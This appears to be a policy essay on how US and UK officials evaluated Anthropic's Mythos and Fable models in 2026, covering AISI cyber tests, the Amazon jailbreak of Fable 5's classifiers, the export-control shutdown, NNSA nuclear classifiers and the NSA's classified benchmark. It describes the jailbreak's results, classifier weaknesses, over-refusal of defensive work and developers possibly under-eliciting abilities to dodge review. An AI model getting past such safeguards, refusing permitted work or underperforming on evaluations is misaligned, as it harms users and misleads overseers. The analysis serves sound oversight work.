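The later delays had little to do with anyone's skill at testing. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models, and the two were in court. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April, the day before the White House meeting, that civilian agencies were asking whether they could use the model and that the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic. CISA, meanwhile, had lost more than a third of its staff. On 21 April Axios reported that CISA had been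 briefed on the model but still had no access to it, while more than 40 companies and organisations were already using it to look for flaws.

### The test on a simulated company network

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared within a week of the announcement. Its main exercise was The Last Ones, the practice network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the model starts with access to the network already in place. AISI ran Mythos Preview ten times with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. It finished all 32 steps in three attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps on the same budget. (Its lower average of 9.8, mentioned earlier, came from a smaller budget.)

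Mythos Preview completed three of its ten runs, and those three account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it took in total. Its seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the three complete runs.

AISI also tested the model on a set of separate hacking puzzles. It solved the expert-level ones 73% of the time. No model could solve any of those before April 2025.

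The practice network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

On 13 May the institute published more results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It had since received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. This version also completed Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial network that the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

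### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the standard exact method gives an interval of about 7% to 65%. Three or more successes would occur only about one time in 40 if the true rate were 7%, and so would three or fewer if it were 65%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

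The two intervals overlap a great deal, so 3 and 6 successes are weak evidence that the newer version was better at this exercise. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would divide nine successes in their twenty attempts at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, but that was also only three successes. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both succeeded three times, but ten attempts each are too few to show that they were equally capable.

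Small samples are much better at showing that something is possible. A single complete run proves that the model can take over this network without help, and an attacker may need only one success. Even if the true success rate were 7%, the bottom of the interval, ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one success. However, a real company's defenders might notice the early failures, and the interval doesn't apply to other networks, which could be easier or harder.

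### What AISI added to Anthropic's claims

AISI's most obvious contribution was to check Anthropic's claims independently. Anthropic had a commercial interest in being known for the most powerful model, and most of its evidence was secret. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took AISI's report as independent support for the claim that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at identifying security vulnerabilities. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *That Mythos moment*, thought the report supported a position between hype and dismissal.

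Willison concludes slightly more than the test showed. Anthropic's most striking claim was that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software, including in every major operating system and web browser. AISI tested whether the model could solve puzzles and attack a practice network, and left finding flaws in real systems for later study. It therefore confirmed that the model was unusually capable at cyberattacks, but not the claim that had caused most of the alarm.

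AISI may also have contributed before the announcement, as it later described its work as pre-deployment testing. Anthropic's system card reports that an unnamed outside tester saw the model complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, the first model to do so, and fail on a simulated industrial one. That looks very much like AISI's test, although the card estimates that the corporate attack would take an expert over 10 hours and AISI estimates 20. If AISI was the tester, Anthropic had the government's result when it published its own claims. However, Anthropic attributes the restricted release to its own findings, so there is no sign that the government's result changed the decision.

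AISI could also run the same exercise on rival firms' models. Its April comparison included several OpenAI models, and the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A developer can test a competitor's model once it's on sale, but would rarely get access to an unreleased version or one without safeguards. The comparison was useful to policymakers because GPT-5.5's result suggested a second firm had built a model of at least roughly similar ability. If so, Anthropic's restraint would give defenders extra time, but perhaps only a few months.

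AISI had records going back to 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with the earlier trend. In November 2025 it estimated that the best models' time horizon, at an 80% success rate, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI didn't know whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth.

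The 4.7-month figure seems fairly robust, since leaving out any one model still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software tasks. The estimates for the newest models are much less reliable. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even on a small token budget, so the tests could not measure how much more it could do.

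These findings reached at least one minister. In press coverage reposted by longform.social, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan said cyber capabilities were advancing much faster than the government had expected.

### The sceptics

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that security experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, but that some rejected the most alarming claims. One American official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios the firm was using the model to win friends in government. The same official thought the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, and people who distrust a developer's warnings have, if anything, more reason to want an official test.

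The sceptics with the best evidence doubted that Mythos Preview was much better than existing tools at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected their arguments. In curl, heavily checked software that moves data across the internet, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. AISLE, a security startup, claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw that someone else has already found is probably easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result is weaker evidence than curl's.

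Epoch AI, a research organisation, weighed these objections against about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. On exploit writing, it estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. It was much less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 average, but Project Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on finding them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

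Epoch AI, relying partly on AISI's tests, judged that the sceptics had a good case about finding flaws but a poor one about exploiting them. The government's tests therefore helped settle an argument in which the government had taken no part. But Epoch AI and METR had also tested the model before release, so governments were not the only independent testers with early access.

### Did officials only catch up?

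Nothing published suggests that a government tester knew of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking capability before Anthropic did, or found an important ability that Anthropic had missed.

Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Project Glasswing's partners received on 7 April, and it treats AISI's May results as results for the stronger version. If that is right, AISI's April report described a weaker model than the one some 50 organisations already had, because AISI received the newer version only after that report. For about a month, until AISI's second report on 13 May, the only official results would have understated what those organisations could do with the model.

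AISI's confirmation was still a contribution in itself, though a narrower one. Before its report, a bank or a foreign government had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. The report gave them a test result from a body with nothing to sell, a comparison with rival models, and a warning that the ability was likely to spread. It also gave organisations practical advice on updates, access controls and logging, and pointed them to a certification scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre. A private evaluator could have produced the measurements, but would have found it harder to connect them to a national cyber agency that businesses already knew.

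The United States had trouble getting help to the people who needed it. Industries that run essential services have often looked to CISA for guidance on which threats to deal with first, but CISA did not have the model for at least the first two weeks after the announcement. In June, the month of Executive Order 14409, Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders were privately complaining that the White House's cyber office had not properly explained how to use Mythos Preview to scan their own systems.

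## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either version without a licence, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the American government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Officials acted after a warning from Amazon, and it is still unclear how far they relied on their own tests.

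### Testing before the release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking abilities. The most important safeguards were classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would, in theory, still reach only harmless work.

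According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private evaluators and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards in the weeks before launch. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities at once. Anthropic gave only the total hours, so the government's share is unknown.

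Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the model went offline. Anthropic's system card lists several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This doesn't prove that CAISI found nothing, since the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments that month.

Anthropic also claims that the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). But the administration had already threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut that company off without needing a threat. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so some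 officials wanted to restrict Anthropic's models before anyone at Amazon had tested Fable 5.

### Amazon's warning

Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon promptly reported the findings to Anthropic.

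The government heard the news from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. On 11 June he mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every frontier developer's models. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* relays a somewhat different account published by Politico, whose source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

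On either account, officials learned of the bypass at most two days after Anthropic did, but they heard about it from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of its Glasswing partners. Amazon had little obvious financial reason to exaggerate the problem, which makes its warning more credible. But that doesn't show whether Jassy or the officials who heard from him understood how serious the technical finding was.

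### The directive and the shutdown

The administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June and demanded that it fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic said the government gave the company 90 minutes. After several tense calls, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Washington time.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any "foreign person" access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It also covered foreigners living in the United States, under a doctrine that treats releasing technology to them as a "deemed export" to their home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that queried Fable 5 about once a minute, and lost access at 9:59 pm.

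Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, but this settled few of the factual disputes. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's report, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter is good evidence of what he ordered, but accounts of the reasons come mostly from anonymous officials and Anthropic.

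### Two accounts of the same day

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic had not taken the government's request seriously enough. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic disputes nearly all of this.

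| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic or people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It gave users the full cyber abilities of the more dangerous model | It exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Who found it? | Amazon and five other companies | The firm understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It brushed off hours of requests | It never refused a fix, and officials gave no details in their first call |
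| Had the government agreed to the release? | Officials tried to get Anthropic to pause | The government explicitly approved it |

Some of these accounts may be less contradictory than they look. The official who describes the attempted pause in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) may have been talking about 12 June, in which case the government could also have approved the original release. If Anthropic believed that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, it had little reason to withdraw a product on 90 minutes' notice. An official who believed the opposite would see the same response as reckless. The argument over Anthropic's conduct therefore depends heavily on how serious the jailbreak was.

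The administration had a reasonable case for caution. Anthropic had warned that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and a partner had beaten the safeguards within days. If the warning was right, every hour of access gave attackers an opportunity. Anthropic's complaint about the process is also strong, because it had to respond when officials had given it only verbal evidence.

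Officials also offered reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. One told Axios that the model should stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with the company. These reasons would call for different remedies, since a better classifier would not keep out a customer who should not have access.

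### What the government's own testers contributed

A senior White House official claimed that the NSA had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. This could mean that the NSA confirmed the technique worked, which Anthropic did not deny, or that it judged the results dangerous, which Anthropic did deny. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the NSA's findings.

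Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the official explanation to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the decision was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But Transformer found that CAISI was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. CAISI's director did receive a briefing on the model's abilities and, on the Monday after the shutdown, joined technical meetings with Anthropic.

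CAISI later tested both the original safeguards and their replacements. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though it had an obvious interest in reporting their opinion favourably. If its account is accurate, the government's specialists thought well of the same safeguards whose failure had led to the ban. That opinion and the decision to impose the ban could both be right, since strong safeguards may still have one weak spot.

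### How much does a jailbreak add?

The two sides had no agreed way to measure how much the Amazon technique helped an attacker. That gain is the difference between what the model does once someone uses the jailbreak and what an attacker could already do with other tools. An assessor would need to know both, as well as what the model can do without safeguards.

Suppose a model without safeguards can complete 70 of 100 hacking tasks, and the best public alternative can complete 40. A jailbreak that lets users complete 30 of those 40 gets past the safeguards but gives users nothing they couldn't already do with the alternative. A jailbreak that lets them complete 60 of the 100 adds at least 20 tasks that the alternative can't complete. An official who knows only that the model did something forbidden can't tell which kind of jailbreak occurred.

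Anthropic tried to measure the gain by giving other models the problems in Amazon's report. Several models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* likewise describes the reported abilities as, by all accounts, not cutting-edge.

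This is good evidence that Amazon's particular results gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, because Amazon may have tried it only on easy problems. A stronger test would check whether the technique let Fable 5 solve problems that otherwise only Mythos 5 could solve. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe such a test. It also doesn't give the prompts or computing budgets for the comparison, so it is unclear whether the other models had to search for the flaws or, as in AISLE's test, only to recognise them.

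Part of the disagreement is about policy, and better testing would not resolve it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts two grounds for restricting a model. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government acts only if the model materially expands what an adversary can already do. Anthropic's defence works only under this approach, because a capability-based approach lets the government restrict a model simply for having a sensitive ability.

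Hoefer thinks there are serious arguments for both approaches. Restricting an ability that is available everywhere hurts American firms and barely slows a determined attacker. But a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The capability-based approach is also easier to administer, so officials could adopt it by default. Applied consistently, it would cover nearly every frontier model, and perhaps the weaker ones that reproduced Amazon's results, but the government restricted only Anthropic's two.

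### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The draft runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones, as ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports. Assessors would consider four things:

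- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
- Ease of weaponization: how much skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

The first criterion depends on the date. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the draft uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before its public disclosure would have helped an attacker a great deal. Today it would add nothing, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw. A score therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison, and somebody has to revise it as public models improve.

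A technique can also score high on one of the four criteria and low on another. If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain but possibly high on ease of use. Its overall score would then depend heavily on how the scale weighs the two, and the companies drafting the scale sell AI models or access to them. A government tester such as AISI, with access to several developers' models, would be well placed to check the companies' scores.

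### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. The first concession came on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, in which Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees work with it again, but kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This suggests that officials now cared at least as much about who had access as about what the model would refuse.

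Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused ordinary defensive work, so the classifier made the model less useful to some of them. If Anthropic is right that the technique revealed nothing new, the classifier also added very little safety.

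Anthropic also set out several commitments to the government, some of which continued existing work:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies early access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own staff to help them test.
- It will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share new safeguards so that they can test them.
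- It will provide computing power for government testing and form teams to work on shared research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary common standard for security and evaluation.

The first two commitments would address weaknesses in how the June dispute unfolded. Officials who had tested the safeguards for weeks would be better prepared to judge a report like Amazon's, and they could hear about it directly from the developer. But the commitments don't determine how severe a jailbreak must be before the government can withdraw a model.

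### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, reportedly after the two White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy raised concerns. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration would approve customers case by case, and it was unclear what criteria they had to meet. According to the same article, officials hoped the delay would let intelligence agencies find threats before attackers could use the model.

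OpenAI complied. It had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and on 26 June it opened a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in its announcement that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and developers. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the company would work with the government on a more sustainable approach.

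The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had given OpenAI clearance: "No such permission is required or granted." Eight days before the report, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic when Anthropic argued.

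### Using a legal power without an agreed test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Fable 5 came out. The order let developers choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out mandatory licensing. Agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing cyber abilities and had not yet done so when Amazon's warning arrived. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the export control directive in effect imposed the mandatory approval that the order had ruled out, with even less process than the voluntary system.

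The Commerce Department instead used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Kessler told Congress that these letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications get. This makes them quick, which helps in an emergency, but it also meant the department could act without persuading other agencies that its technical judgement was sound.

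The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals from everywhere. Foreigners who use Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights, the numbers that make it work. The department might argue that someone could collect enough answers to train an imitation, but the essay calls this argument weak because existing rules exempt some software even though a skilled person could reconstruct its source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June.

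A clearer statute would settle who may stop a release, but officials would still need to decide what evidence justifies stopping one. CAISI could already test models without safeguards, but Hoefer says a published standard linking particular findings to particular restrictions is missing. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

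Kessler told the committee that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. That may persuade some to submit their models earlier, but it could also discourage outside researchers from reporting what they find, if reporting a problem of uncertain severity can get a partner's product taken off the market. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic.

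## Classified knowledge: nuclear safeguards and the NSA's cyber benchmark

Companies made the discoveries about Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and officials heard about them afterwards. Nuclear weapons should be different, because the government knows how to build them and the law stops almost everyone else from finding out. If only a government can do some part of capability assessment, it is probably the nuclear part. In June 2026 President Trump applied the same idea to hacking by ordering a secret test to determine which models have dangerous cyber abilities. It is less clear that secret knowledge gives the government as much of an advantage in hacking.

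### Why a company can't mark its own nuclear test

An AI company can easily ask its model how to build a nuclear weapon, but the knowledge needed to grade the answer is mostly secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing and making nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it, and only people with a security clearance and an official need to know may see it. Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas most other classified information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be. On the government's reading of the Act, a physicist at an AI company who worked out a correct grading guide from public textbooks could have created a classified document that she could not legally show her colleagues.

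The courts have never settled whether the government can claim secrecy over ideas that private citizens develop on their own. In 1979 the government won a temporary order that stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. An AI company would take a serious legal risk by finding out where the law stands. It can lawfully test whether its model knows published physics. The greater worry is whether the model can work out what hasn't been published, and only people with clearances can check those answers.

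Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear warheads, to test whether its models would share sensitive nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top-secret computing environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before.

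Anthropic was already selling both models when the specialists tested them, so a serious finding would have come too late to keep the public from using them. Anthropic didn't disclose the results, so outsiders don't know whether either model could have helped a weapons programme, or whether the government learned something about Claude that Anthropic's own testers had missed.

### Passing on the warning signs

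After a year of red-teaming, NNSA staff had a good idea of which conversations were dangerous, but they couldn't explain all their reasons to Anthropic, whose staff lacked clearances. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA instead drew up a list of indicators that separate conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, so they could learn what to look for without learning all the reasons behind it.

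Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen. NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic had promised its users privacy, so to check the labels, Anthropic took some example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

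By August 2025 the classifier was running on a share of Claude's real traffic. Anthropic also offered to describe its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This was sensible because NNSA's warning signs should be just as useful for monitoring other companies' chatbots.

This is the clearest example so far of officials supplying something a firm couldn't have produced. It contributes to safeguards but reveals little about capability, because the classifier sorts conversations by subject and apparent purpose and doesn't test whether Claude's answer to a dangerous question would have worked.

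### What 96% accuracy leaves out

In Anthropic's test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. These percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. For example, a classifier that missed 12 of 231 harmful prompts and passed all 85 harmless ones would produce the same percentages.

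A perfect score on about 85 harmless prompts does not rule out a 1% error rate, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 43% chance of making no mistakes on 85 of them. That rate would matter a great deal in real use, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear topics has an innocent reason. If people had a million conversations with Claude about nuclear topics and 100 were dangerous, the classifier would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones but also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

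Once the classifier was running, events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, and it wrongly flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together, which gives more context. The combination may well work, but Anthropic hasn't published its error rate.

The share of dangerous conversations that the classifier misses is even harder to know. Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators, and NNSA's examples also shaped the test prompts, so the test may have been easier than real use. Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept a fresh set of prompts for the final score, as AISI does with its cyber tasks. Someone with a real weapons programme would presumably try to avoid the warning signs, perhaps by spreading technical questions over many conversations. Anthropic reports one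 success in real use, when the classifier caught the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That was a fair blind test, but the red-teamers were deliberately writing alarming prompts.

### What the June order says about hacking

Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a role that looks similar to the NNSA's, but with more power over which models receive special treatment. The order, which the White House published on 2 June 2026, gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials, none of whom has a veto.

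"Such a determination" could mean only the choice of threshold, or it could also include the decision about each model. Most commentators assume that the NSA's director does both, and the order doesn't name anyone else to decide.

Developers can then join a voluntary framework. They may ask the government whether a model they are still developing is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Public release could come considerably later than release to partners, though news reports often describe the access period as 30 days before public release. Project Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview for weeks before its official public announcement. Under the order's timetable, the government would have had the model before those partners did.

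The order also bars using this section to require a licence, preclearance or permit to release a model. This condition was as much political as legal. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports that Trump rejected an earlier version, which had a 90-day period, hours before he was due to sign it. David Sacks welcomed the shorter period because it would let developers comply without delaying their releases.

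Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that developers can decline the program but not the NSA's label. The label carries no legal duties, so a developer can still release a model that the NSA says is covered. But a developer that declined to cooperate would have reason to worry about how officials might use their other powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut down two models already in use.

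### The framework that companies couldn't photograph

The agencies finished the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and an official said the administration was talking to many more companies. Trump's order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so many people expected to be able to read the framework. The official told Axios that the government wouldn't necessarily broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

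On 4 August officials reviewed the framework with selected companies at the White House. Axios reported that officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so even the companies in the room had to rely on memory. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) adds that officials told the same companies about plans for a public event to promote the framework.

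What the public knows of the contents comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Their account, as Axios reported it, includes these points:

- A covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition.
- Open models are outside the framework, which also disclaims any restriction on them after release.
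- During the 30 days, developers would limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model together.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release and not early versions.

Officials would have a month or less with a nearly finished model, which limits how much the government can learn. Waiting until then avoids wasting their time on unfinished versions, but it also delays what they learn. The reported framework has no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release.

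Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's argument that officials were choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products and which customers could have them. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to produce the key documents.

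Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that officials sent to Protect Democracy on 30 October. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Officials' reasons for withholding it included the exemption for classified national security information. That is hard to reconcile with what the official had implied to Axios in August. Either the official was speaking imprecisely, or the government had classified at least part of the document by October.

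The index is also the best public evidence that anyone has used the process. It lists 28 records, nearly all of them emails to AI developers, that name the partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, five weeks before officials finished the framework, and the latest is from 17 September, so officials were vetting customers both before and after they agreed rules for doing it. The index doesn't show that the NSA had run its benchmark on any model, or that a developer had handed one over for the 30 days. As of early November 2026, officials had not published the framework.

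### How much needs to be secret?

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test tasks. If the NSA published them, developers could train their models on them, deliberately or accidentally, and the scores would mean less. Some tasks might also be based on real weaknesses in government systems, which foreign intelligence services could exploit.

Officials have less reason to hide the threshold for review than to hide how they assess models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) points out that American export rules have long published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She argues that the NSA should state which categories of ability trigger a review, so that developers can tell before training ends whether a model is likely to need one.

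Finding a good public threshold is harder for AI than for encryption. De Mooy discusses the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure in advance. Earlier American rules set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. But as methods improve, developers can get more ability from the same computing power, and a little extra training can change what a model does without pushing it over the threshold. She would therefore use a public number only to decide which models to examine more closely, and combine it with tests of dangerous capabilities. If the threshold were a published list of abilities, a developer could try to avoid review by making little effort to elicit them.

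The review procedure has the least reason to be secret, since knowing when the 30 days begin or who hears an appeal wouldn't help anyone attack a computer. De Mooy wants officials to let a release go ahead when time runs out unless they invoke a specific legal power and explain why. She also asks for written reasons, a right of appeal, and yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed and what they decided. These proposals would let Congress check whether the process was working without seeing the test questions.

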